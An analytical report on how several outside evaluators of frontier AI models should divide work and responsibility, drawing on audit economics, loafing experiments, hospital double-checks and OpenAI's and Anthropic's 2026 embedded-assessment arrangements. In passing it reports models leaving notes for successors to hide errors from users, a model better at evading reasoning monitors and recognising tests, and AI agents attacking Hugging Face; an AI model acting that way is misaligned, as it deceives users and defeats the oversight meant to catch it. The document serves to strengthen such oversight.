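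Pairing a big firm with a small one mattered for policy because the European Commission was considering it as a way to bring smaller firms into the market for large audits. AI developers might pair an established evaluator with a newcomer for the same reason, since the field is small. Deng and colleagues give some reason to worry that the newcomer would take on part of the blame that kept the established evaluator careful, without being as good at the work. But their result follows from assumptions about accounting firms. Field studies of joint audits, covered in a later section, are the better test of whether the effect is large.

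### How much effort two evaluators would choose

A simpler calculation, using hypothetical numbers, illustrates how free-riding could affect AI evaluators.

Suppose an evaluator loses L if a flaw goes undetected, through damage to its reputation or lost work. It can choose its probability p of finding the flaw, at a cost of cp²/2. Because p is squared, each further improvement costs more than the last. An evaluator working alone expects to lose

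L(1−p) + cp²/2.

Raising p slightly saves the evaluator L per unit and costs it cp per unit, so it stops at p = L/c. If L/c = 0.8, it finds 80% of flaws.

Now add evaluator B, which finds the flaw with probability q, and suppose that the misses are independent. Each evaluator suffers the full loss L, but only if both of them miss. A's expected loss becomes

L(1−p)(1−q) + cp²/2.

A's effort now matters only when B misses a flaw, so A chooses p = (L/c)(1−q). B does the same, and in equilibrium both choose (L/c)/(1+L/c), which is 0.8/1.8 or about 0.44. Together they find 1 − 0.56², or 69% of flaws, compared with 80% for A alone.

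If they also share the blame, so that each loses only L/2 after a joint miss, each chooses 0.29 and together they find 49% of the flaws, about three fifths of what one evaluator found alone.

| Arrangement | Each evaluator's p | Flaws found by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 0.80 | 80% |
| Two, each bearing the full loss of a joint miss | 0.44 | 69% |
| Two, each bearing half the loss of a joint miss | 0.29 | 49% |
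| Two, each losing L whenever it misses a flaw itself | 0.80 | 96% |

L is only the evaluator's own loss, and most of the harm from a biological weapon would fall on other people. If L covered all the harm that a missed flaw does, the pair would be sensibly saving effort by settling for 69%. In that case, 0.44 each would give the lowest total of effort and harm they could achieve, lower than one evaluator at 0.8.

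The result also depends on L/c. When each of the two bears the full loss, they find more flaws than one evaluator as long as L/c is below about 0.62. (With k = L/c, the pair finds 1 − 1/(1+k)², which is greater than k whenever k + k² is less than 1.) An evaluator with little at stake or very expensive tests finds little on its own, so B's testing adds more than is lost when A tests less. Free-riding does the most damage when a single evaluator would have found most of the flaws. But if the two share the loss equally, they find fewer flaws than one evaluator at every value of L/c up to 1. So it matters a great deal whether outsiders blame both evaluators fully or divide a fixed amount of blame between them.

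### Publishing the findings separately

In the calculation so far, A loses nothing if it misses a flaw that B finds, because the flaw comes to light anyway. But suppose A's reputation suffers just as much in that case, since everyone can see that A overlooked something B found. Then A loses L whenever it misses a flaw, whatever B does, so it faces the same choice as when it worked alone and returns to p = 0.8. B does the same, and together they find 96% of flaws. If their misses were correlated at ρ = 0.5, they would find 88%, which is still better than one evaluator.

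The remedy requires the evaluators to publish separate findings on the same claim. In a joint report, B's discovery is credited to the team, and nobody outside learns that A missed it. The evaluators could also hide the miss by comparing notes before they publish, which is another reason for each to record its conclusions before they do.

An embarrassment penalty of a little under half of L, the loss from a joint miss, is enough to bring the pair back to 80%. But publishing separately doesn't help enough if outsiders blame each evaluator less because there are two. If A and B each lose only L/2 for any miss, they choose 0.4 each and together find 64%.

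The calculation so far has also assumed that a missed flaw always comes to light eventually, which is doubtful for AI models. A model could be above the biological threshold for its whole commercial life without anyone using it to build a weapon, and the evaluator that cleared it would lose nothing for its mistake. If only a quarter of missed flaws come to light after release, an evaluator working alone expects to lose only a quarter of L for a miss, and chooses p = 0.2. If B also examines the claim and publishes separately, A loses L whenever B finds a flaw that A missed, and a quarter of L on average when both miss. Each settles at p = 0.5, and together they find 75% of flaws. In this case B makes A more accountable, because B's work is the main way A's mistakes become known.

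This seems to me the best answer to the free-riding argument, but it works only if the evaluators' reports are comparable. If A had four days with the model and B had twenty, A's miss may reflect its access more than its skill, so both reports should state the conditions of testing. Contracts that let the developer withhold confidential material could hide the finding that would embarrass A. An evaluator that is afraid of missing something might also object to everything. The calculation includes no penalty for false alarms, but a real developer would soon stop listening to an evaluator that always objects.

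### Experiments on pairs who share a task

Psychologists call reduced effort in groups *social loafing*, and several have tested whether it cancels the benefit of a second checker. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people, nearly all students, run a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. One of their tasks was to check an automatic system's diagnoses against the raw data. Half worked alone. The others believed a partner was monitoring the same system and only the team's performance would count.

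People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, and those with a partner checked 85, about 25% fewer. The two partners together covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone, but with so few participants the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size. The gap between the two groups also grew during the session, as people working alone checked slightly more and those with a partner checked slightly less.

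The automatic system never failed in that experiment, so the experiment measured participants' effort but not their success at finding failures. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reported two experiments that did include failures. Participants who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and as a pair they did no better than one person. But those who expected individual feedback afterwards checked about as much as people working alone, and their teams did find more failures. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) had already found that people with a partner checked more when they expected individual tracking and feedback.

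This is fairly direct support for separate publication. The participants had the same partner and the same task, and knowing that somebody would see how each of them had done restored their effort. Feedback from an experimenter is also a milder consequence than a public report by a rival.

Loafing doesn't always happen, though. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had people search simulated mammograms for a hidden letter E, which appeared in 10% of the images. In the first experiment, some of the 60 participants worked alone and others believed they were half of a team. Team members couldn't see their partner's results and again expected to be evaluated only as a team, but they searched as long and as thoroughly as the people working alone. Individuals found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%, slightly more than the 65%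 predicted for two independent searchers. Pairs also raised more false alarms, an average of 3.0 compared with 1.6 for individuals.

In a second experiment, with 57 participants, the second searcher saw marks that supposedly came from the first searcher but that the experimenter had scripted. The marks were correct for most of the session and then disappeared. Second searchers spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for first searchers and 7.6 for people working alone. The difference between second searchers and people working alone wasn't statistically significant. When the marks disappeared, pairs still found 67% of the targets, compared with 36% for individuals.

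Cymek suggests that competing tasks and a heavier workload may encourage loafing, which could explain why people loafed at the chemical plant but not in the search for the letter E. Earlier research also found more loafing on easy tasks, where people feel that they are just duplicating someone else's work. AI evaluation looks more like the letter search in this respect, because drawing out a dangerous ability is hard and an evaluator has good reason to think that the other might miss something. But evaluators are often short of time and have other projects, like the people at the plant.

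The first checker's reputation may also matter. Cymek describes an earlier study in which people checked a document after somebody else. They spent less time and missed more errors when the first checker had been highly reliable, but not when the first checker had been less reliable. In a chemical-plant study, people who could see a reliable partner's results also cut back their own checks substantially, although the pairs still found more defects than individuals did. If these findings carry over to AI evaluation, B is most likely to check less thoroughly when A is well known and B has already seen A's report.

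The participants in these studies were mostly students paid a small amount for about an hour of their time. Evaluators are organisations with reputations to protect, and their staff may care a great deal about the result. The experiments show that loafing can cancel the benefit of a second checker under some conditions, but not how often those conditions hold in AI evaluation.

### Double-checking medicines in hospitals

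Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a medicine before a child receives it. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital, then compared the observations with the patients' records to identify errors.

The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses nearly always complied, but only 36 of the checks (1.0%) were independent. Another 92.5% were *primed*, meaning that the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the dose she had calculated. The required checks had no significant association with errors. The odds ratio was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), so the data are compatible with either a useful reduction in errors or a modest increase.

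Double-checking was optional for the other 1,577 doses, and nurses chose it for 416. Errors in those 416 were less likely (odds ratio 0.71, 0.54 to 0.95) and potentially less severe. Perhaps nurses check more carefully when they have chosen to check. But the study was observational, and the nurses who asked for a second check may have been more careful in general or had a quieter shift. We also can't conclude much about independent checks, because there were only 36.

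Interviews and observations in other paediatric units suggest how a rule can lead to checks of this kind. According to *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, two registered nurses had to sign for each medicine, and nurses used primed checks as a practical way to get both signatures. The researchers called the process "performative at best". Nurses were short of time and colleagues, and some saw little point in repeating a check on a familiar medicine whose dose hadn't changed for days.

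Two people can also check the same step and both miss a mistake in it. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that a double-check could have caught before the drug reached the simulated patient. Double-checking caught none of them, and in 14 cases the nurses had checked the incorrect step together without noticing the mistake.

Other comparisons are only slightly more favourable. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. Westbrook and colleagues found that a double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes. If both findings held in one hospital, nurses would spend about 124 hours on double-checks for each error they prevented. A systematic review cited in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial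 doses in Intensive Care Units* found insufficient evidence that double-checking lowers error rates, and noted that most of the studies hadn't established whether the checks were independent.

A developer could satisfy a rule requiring two evaluators much as these nurses satisfied theirs. Evaluator A would test the model and write a report, and evaluator B would read the report, ask a few questions and add its name. To make B examine the model itself, the rule would have to require B to choose its own tests and record its conclusion before seeing A's.

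## Separate evaluators for separate subjects at OpenAI and Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both divided their outside evaluations largely by subject. This removes the temptation to rely on another evaluator's work, as a nurse might sign for a colleague's dose without checking the calculation. If evaluator A tests what a model knows about biology and evaluator B examines the systems that monitor the model for misbehaviour, outsiders will learn about those systems only if B does its job, and they will know B is responsible for any mistakes in that work. But some questions may fall outside every evaluator's subject, and then no outsider examines them.

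### Reasons to divide the work by subject

No evaluator is expert in everything. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), a submission to the US standards agency, says that any single organisation would struggle to hire leading experts in all the subjects relevant to AI safety. OpenAI was explaining why developers need outside partners, but evaluators have the same problem. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that METR lacks expertise in fields such as cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons.

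Two evaluators can find more flaws if each specialises than if both examine every subject. Suppose a model's flaws are equally likely to concern biology or monitoring, and evaluator A specialises in biology and evaluator B in monitoring. If each spends all its time on its own subject and finds 80% of the flaws there, together they find 80% of all the flaws. If each instead divides its time equally between the subjects, it might find 60% of the flaws in its own subject and 20% in the other. If their misses are independent, the pair then finds 1 − 0.4 × 0.8, or 68%, of the flaws.

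But some flaws may belong to neither subject, such as a bad interaction between two safeguards. Evaluators assigned separate subjects would find none of these, while two evaluators free to look anywhere might still find 68% of them. If 15% of all flaws lie outside both subjects, the two arrangements find the same share overall, because 80% of the remaining 85% is 68%. Above 15%, evaluators with separate subjects find fewer. The case for a split therefore depends heavily on how well the boundaries are drawn.

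Another reason to divide the work is that a developer may not want any one outsider to hold all its secrets, particularly one that also works with a competitor. METR, for example, works with both OpenAI and Anthropic. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive either time. If the work is divided, a thief who breaks into a biology evaluator might get material about pathogens but not the developer's training code. Dividing the information this way also stops honest evaluators from combining it.

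A developer can also start with a narrow engagement and widen it once both sides trust each other. METR's work with Anthropic seems to have followed this pattern. In October 2025 METR published a review of one pilot risk report. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring. Anthropic could still veto publication of the review that METR released in May, and METR said it wanted to limit the company's control to redactions. By mid-October six METR employees had broad access to Anthropic's internal systems, and Anthropic had given up any veto over their findings. The change took about a year, and public pressure after the summer's AI incidents may have contributed as much as trust did.

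Dividing subjects between evaluators weakens one check on their work, because no rival publishes on the same claim. If only evaluator A examines biology, its mistakes may stay hidden until somebody misuses the model, so A has less to fear from testing carelessly.

### OpenAI's four agreements

In September 2026 Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Ten days later OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to work on separate subjects. All four subjects concern *alignment*, which is whether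 a model does what its developers intend, or the safeguards that should catch a model that doesn't.

Apollo Research has perhaps the most ambitious mandate. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that align or control them or their successors. OpenAI has already seen similar behaviour. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions advising future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user.

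Apollo will assess four claims: that OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive to subvert controls, that strong tests do not draw out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them, and that OpenAI could detect a model's reasoning about subversion if it occurred.

A good reason to give all four claims to one evaluator is that they depend on each other. If a model can hide its reasoning, clean test results and clean internal records are weak evidence that it never tried to misbehave. An evaluator that checked only the records could easily reach a reassuring conclusion that another evaluator's work on detection had already undermined.

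METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results. It will look for misaligned behaviour, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities and decide what to look for next, within the chosen run and the agreed limits. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a broader assessment of its monitoring, but the two have yet to settle the scope. A footnote in OpenAI's announcement, quoted by the newsletter thezvi, acknowledges that the alignment assessment is less expansive than METR had proposed. METR had wanted a broad survey of misalignment and asked to analyse internal incidents.

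Transluce will evaluate OpenAI's own evaluations in a six-week pilot on OpenAI's premises, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will review the tests that OpenAI runs, after the later stages of training, for behaviours such as deception, manipulation and *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task properly. OpenAI and Transluce also intend to hold an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and information on how test results affect release decisions.

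Goodfire specialises in *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will use Goodfire's software to monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and help OpenAI correct it.

| Evaluator | Subject | Team and duration | Access | Publication | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models subvert controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | Relevant code, data and training results; agreed models, including saved versions from training; staff chosen by OpenAI | Two reports, with confidential evidence redacted | The public |
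| METR | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | A first phase limited to one run | Samples of saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour, and monitoring records | Findings, with confidential material redacted | The public |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Staff on site for six weeks | Selected models, tests, results and safety documents; selected researchers | Findings, except results about internal-only models | OpenAI and the public |
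| Goodfire | Monitoring and correcting models during training | Embedded researchers in a continuing collaboration | Internal models and systems | Findings as the work progresses | OpenAI's researchers |

Goodfire's agreement provides a different kind of assurance from the other three in the table, if it provides any. Assurance is for people outside the developer, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* confirms that OpenAI's own researchers are the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work. The newsletter thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work. It also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. That refusal suggests Goodfire is not desperate to please OpenAI. Still, Goodfire is there to help improve the models, which puts it in a poor position to judge those improvements.

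Apollo faces a milder version of this problem. It has worked with OpenAI for some time, including on a test of training methods that OpenAI designed to prevent scheming. That experience should help Apollo know where to look, but Apollo may also have to judge methods it helped to study.

OpenAI's terms allow it to redact confidential information from Apollo's reports, including evidence behind the conclusions, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The rules are stricter for what Apollo learns in conversations. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.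 Readers would then know that something was missing, but probably not what the engineer had said.

### Anthropic's three levels of access

Anthropic described its own arrangement on 15 October 2026. According to a Reuters story carried by CNA, the company is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which they can challenge publicly. Those in the third have similar publication rights and access similar to an employee's.

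METR is in the third tier. Its six people have Anthropic's hardware and office space, and can see roughly what the company's own risk assessment teams can see. They don't have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices.

SecureBio, which is in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which sets out the company's argument for how dangerous its models are. SecureBio had already published a pilot review of the previous report, and Anthropic said it would consider wider access and publication rights after this review. The planned collaboration with Faculty covers model evaluations, adversarial testing and whether models behave as intended. It was at an early stage in October, with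 less access than METR has.

So Anthropic divides the work by depth as well as by subject. METR has a general view of the company, and the others have narrower tasks. If someone at METR reads an internal incident report that contradicts a safety claim, they can pursue the matter even if it wasn't on a list of subjects. OpenAI's assessors have less freedom to do this because each works within an agreed scope.

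However, the team has only six people, and Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that it will use most of its capacity just keeping up with the documents. Anthropic had compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell replies that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience with the process. He still prefers the arrangement to having none. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in the same article, calls it exactly the type of oversight people have been asking for. Both could be right, since METR can have wide access and still lack the time to examine everything.

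### Who reviewed Anthropic's August risk report

According to its list of publications, METR published a review of the August report's section on misalignment in high-stakes settings on 20 October, and a review of the section on risks from automated research and development on 5 November. SecureBio reviewed the part on chemical and biological weapons, so at least three parts of the report have had an outside reviewer.

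Nobody seems to have reviewed the report as a whole. METR's two reviews each cover a single section, and SecureBio's task covers a single chapter. Outsiders have to judge for themselves whether the chapters together support Anthropic's overall view of the risk.

This matters even if every chapter is good. Suppose each of three reviewers is 90% sure that its chapter reaches the right conclusion. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three chapters are right is 0.9³, or about 73%. The chance could be as high as 90% if the reviewers would all be wrong in the same circumstances. Either way, no reviewer has addressed the combined figure, and the calculation omits any danger that no chapter discusses.

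METR's review of the February 2026 report shows how a question can be missed when a report is split into chapters. In that report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its evidence was mostly about AI research, which it used as an "early proxy" for other fields. Anthropic reasoned that a model that couldn't replace an entry-level AI researcher probably couldn't automate dangerous biology research either.

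METR thought the proxy was probably sound but wanted an explicit argument for it. Perhaps a model could become good at designing pathogens before it became good at AI research. One could test this by comparing models with human experts in each field, but METR did not investigate it deeply because it lacked the expertise. The report also contained two sections on chemical and biological weapons, which were outside METR's mandate and which it did not review. METR noted that these sections might show that the risk from automation in those fields was very low.

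A biology evaluator might not have filled this gap. Someone reviewing a chapter on biological weapons will ask what the model can do in biology, but has no particular reason to ask whether AI research gives an earlier warning. Answering that question requires experts in both AI research and biology, and neither would find it in their own chapter.

METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the overall risk, but it relied substantially on evidence from outside the report. This included its own tests and the months that Opus 4.6 had been in public use without credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field. METR marked its agreement as "uncertain" on the narrower claim that the evidence about AI research was enough to consider the risk low. It also said clearly which sections it had not read for the review, so readers could find the gap in its coverage.

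### Subjects outside OpenAI's four mandates

OpenAI's assessors cover alignment fairly thoroughly. *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes how OpenAI uses fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Transluce will examine tests, METR will look for failures that monitoring missed in one training run, and Apollo's questions also cover adversarial testing and internal use.

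The mandates also overlap in useful ways. METR and Apollo will both look for signs that training has gone wrong, so each may find something the other missed. Apollo's claim that strong tests do not draw out subversion depends on the quality of the tests, which is close to Transluce's subject. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests are poor, Apollo should give less weight to good results from them. But Transluce can't publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. Unless Transluce may share them privately with Apollo, Apollo could rely on a test that Transluce already knows is weak.

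The most serious omission is that none of the four agreements requires an assessor to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. thezvi calls this check the primary function of an embedded evaluator. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI determined in November that its new model GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and the "High" threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. It was also the first model released outside the company to reach "High" for AI self-improvement. OpenAI said that it had applied its strongest safeguards yet.

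An outsider would want to know whether OpenAI put the model in the right categories and whether the safeguards its policy requires for those categories were in place before release. None of the four agreements calls for an evaluator to check this. Other evaluators test OpenAI's models for dangerous capabilities, as SecureBio did with an earlier version of Astra. These tests help show whether the category is right, but not whether the company then did what it had promised.

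Transluce's planned second assessment would come closer to checking OpenAI's compliance with its policy, since it would cover how test results inform release decisions. But OpenAI could pay close attention to its alignment tests and still release a model without a cybersecurity safeguard that the policy requires.

Smaller training runs are another gap. METR's first phase concerns the largest reinforcement learning run, a sensible place to start with limited time, but a model from a smaller run could also behave badly, especially if OpenAI watches it less closely because it is less capable. Apollo's access is limited to agreed models and periods. Its reports will be easier to interpret if they state whether those models included GPT-6.2 Astra. This bears directly on Apollo's claims because OpenAI found that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read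 its reasoning, and that it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

Incidents may fall outside the mandates too. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI let outside researchers investigate. In its report on the incident, METR (2026) notes that OpenAI wrote a separate report, which METR did not see before publication. Confirming the claims in OpenAI's report was outside the scope of the investigation. Readers who knew that outsiders had investigated the attack might assume that they had also checked OpenAI's account. METR asked to analyse internal incidents in its next assessment, but the November agreement covers a training run instead.

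### Who would notice a gap

The evaluators are most likely to notice what they haven't examined, and some of them are allowed to say so. Apollo calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and regards it as an essential part of the pilot. Its reports will include questions it couldn't assess. This should reveal gaps in Apollo's own subject, but it is less likely to reveal a subject that no evaluator covers, because Apollo has no duty to study the other three agreements for what they all leave out.

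Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that OpenAI's employees would know about problems no assessor has asked about. Employees "help you find your blind spots", she says, but only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to them. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

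Employees might therefore have to report awkward information with their employer's knowledge, and recent events at OpenAI make that less attractive. The company dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The ostensible reason, according to thezvi, was that they had shared information inappropriately while collaborating with outsiders on safety. The newsletter takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified. Even if they were, other employees may now hesitate to tell an assessor anything that hasn't been cleared. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would help with this problem.

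The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board could also notice a gap and act on it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, cites trial evidence that the committee has delayed model releases. Zico Kolter, who chairs it, said that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. The group also warns that OpenAI's nonprofit may not be overseeing the company as independently as the restructuring agreements intended. Because the committee is part of OpenAI, outsiders who rely on it still have to trust the company.

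California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has yet tested these allegations. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents that an assessor would never see, but it usually starts after something has gone wrong.

At Anthropic, METR is in a better position to notice a gap, since its access is general and the company can't veto findings about its own practices. METR also wrote two of the three known chapter reviews, so it should have a fair idea of what they left out. But noticing a gap is a by-product of its other work there, and six busy people could miss one.

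### The dispute over OpenAI's terms

The three dismissed researchers all say that OpenAI's terms make it easy for the company to hide what it wants, and that it has backed away from Altman's promise of employee-like access. Mikita Balesni recalls that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access and scope. He asked colleagues why the auditors needed to negotiate when Altman had already made that promise, and nobody had a good answer. Tomek Korbak, who was the technical contact for two of the outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack, says that embedded auditing won't achieve its aims if auditors are "hired to do a specific job".

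Korbak objects to split mandates as such, or at least to a programme that consists only of them. An evaluator hired for a specific job looks for the problems that someone anticipated when defining the job. At OpenAI, the company helps define the job and knows better than the assessor what it leaves out.

Mother Jones focuses on OpenAI's control over its assessors. In many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team and choose which employees the team speaks to. It can also withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. The magazine argues that a truly independent investigation would not let the company decide so much of what is investigated, or give each assessor different terms. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright violations, and the dismissed researchers may have a grievance too. But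 OpenAI and the assessors announced most of the terms these critics object to, so readers can check those terms without relying on the critics.

Different terms of access are harder to criticize. Transluce needs OpenAI's tests and METR needs records from a training run, so giving both the same access would be wasteful. The differences become a problem when they make reports hard to compare, or when the assessor asking the question most awkward for the company gets the least access.

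Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, takes a more moderate view. He calls the scope of METR's assessment extremely narrow, but thinks the four collaborations are a reasonable first step towards broader ones. OpenAI also describes the agreements as a first phase and expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and they can use a set procedure to get OpenAI to confirm what they learn informally. According to ITPro, OpenAI plans to work with several third parties that offer "diverse expertise and approaches", some of them on site and others testing released models or reviewing public documents.

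This reply is a reasonable defence of the narrow engagements. METR's year with Anthropic shows that a limited arrangement can grow, and in its six weeks Transluce may well find weaknesses in OpenAI's tests that a general auditor would overlook. But the reply doesn't answer the complaint about compliance. More expertise of the same kind would give outsiders a better account of alignment at OpenAI, but wouldn't show whether the company keeps its promises. An assessor could start without employee-level access by taking a single recent release, listing what the safety policy required and asking for evidence that OpenAI did each thing.

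If Transluce started when it announced its pilot on 13 November, its six weeks will end around Christmas, and Apollo's four months will run until at least mid-March 2027. OpenAI will then have to decide whether to go ahead with Transluce's longer assessment, and still has to agree with METR on the scope of the broader review of its monitoring.

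## One lead evaluator who answers for the whole

Outside reviewers have covered at least three parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, but none of them answers for its overall conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want one lead auditor, when an audit needs subcontractors, to coordinate them and take responsibility for the audit's scope, assessments, conclusions and reporting.

### The lead's duties

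A lead evaluator is responsible for any gap between two evaluators' mandates. A lead evaluator of Anthropic's February report would have had to address the question METR left open, whether AI research gives early warning of dangerous biology research. The lead could have hired biologists, or reported that the question was still open and expressed less confidence in the overall conclusion.

To answer for the whole, the lead has to know what the others found. Brundage and colleagues say this explicitly only about information security, which companies may have tested under separate contracts. They want the lead to see those findings so that no one overlooks problems that lie between ordinary security risks, such as stolen trade secrets, and risks specific to AI, such as tampering with a model's training data. The same reasoning applies to biology and alignment. A lead that can't read the specialists'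 full reports can do little more than compile their summaries. But giving the lead those reports sacrifices one advantage of a split mandate, that no outsider holds all the developer's secrets.

Brundage and colleagues also expect the lead to combine evidence gathered at different times. If a specialist tested one version of a model in March and the developer released another in June, the lead has to decide whether the March result still applies.

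A lead could also take the title without doing the work. Brundage and colleagues don't want anyone with a direct stake in a developer to lead its audit, though a recent employee of an AI company could do a narrow technical task as a subcontractor. An audit firm might evade this rule by appointing a lead who is a "front" for the subcontractor who does the work. They reply that this can happen with or without conflict-of-interest rules, and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings. They cite evidence that a signature requirement improved results in financial auditing.

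A signature makes it harder for the lead to claim later that somebody else was in charge. But it doesn't give the lead any knowledge of the model, and someone who signs after reading only a summary is the lead in name only. The lead must therefore also have a duty to take part in the work.

A consortium needs a lead too. Otherwise its members can blame each other, as in any joint evaluation.

### How financial auditors divide a group audit

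Large companies often have many subsidiaries in different countries. Several audit firms may examine the subsidiaries, but somebody has to give an opinion on the combined accounts. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets the international rules for this in its *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2022), which applies to accounting periods that began on or after 15 December 2023.

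Under this standard, a *group auditor* directs the *component auditors*, who work on individual subsidiaries or other parts of the business. The partner in charge of the group audit is "ultimately responsible" for meeting the standard, even when others do the work. This partner must establish that the component auditors are competent and have enough time, and must be involved enough to judge whether their conclusions are appropriate. If the partner has serious concerns about a component auditor, the group auditor must obtain the evidence without involving that auditor.

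The group auditor must also check that the combined accounts include every subsidiary that belongs in them. No outside evaluator has a comparable duty at OpenAI.

The group auditor also has to address *aggregation risk*, the chance that errors too small to matter in each part add up to one that matters for the whole. This requires a stricter error limit for each component than for the group. With AI, suppose outsiders would accept a 1% chance of catastrophe from a model, and three evaluators each approve their own subject if its risk is below 1%. The total could be almost 3%. To keep the total within 1%, a lead would have to hold each subject to about 0.3%, or allow more for one and less for the others.

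The group auditor's report normally can't mention the component auditors. If the law requires it to, the report must add that the mention doesn't reduce the group auditor's responsibility. In the Singapore model wording in ISCA's *Conforming amendments to AGSs as a result of SSA 600 (Revised)*, the auditor states that it remains solely responsible for its opinion.

US rules also let the lead auditor divide responsibility with another firm, though normally the lead supervises the other firms and answers for their work. The relevant standard is *AS 1206*, from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies. When responsibility is divided, the lead's report must name the other firm and state how much of the company that firm audited, for example as a percentage of assets or revenue. In the model wording, the lead's opinion on that part is "based solely on the report of Firm ABC".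 According to the Center for Audit Quality (2024), the rule covers fiscal years ending on or after 15 December 2024 and came with other changes that increase the lead's involvement in other auditors' work.

A lead auditor that divides responsibility with another firm must still get written confirmation that the firm is independent and licensed, and determine that somebody has tested how the subsidiary's figures enter the group accounts. If the lead doubts the quality of the other firm's audit, it can't divide responsibility and has to do the necessary work itself, qualify or withhold its opinion, or withdraw.

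Readers of a divided US report know whom to ask about each part, but no firm vouches for all of it. Under the international standard, one firm is responsible for the whole report, but readers usually don't learn who did the work. A law could give AI evaluation both advantages by following the exception in the international standard and requiring the lead evaluator to name every specialist and still answer for their work.

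The US rule on stating each firm's share would be harder to copy. Nobody could say that the biology evaluator covered 30% of the risk without already having the risk estimate that the evaluators are trying to produce. A list of the claims each evaluator checked, and those nobody checked, would be more useful.

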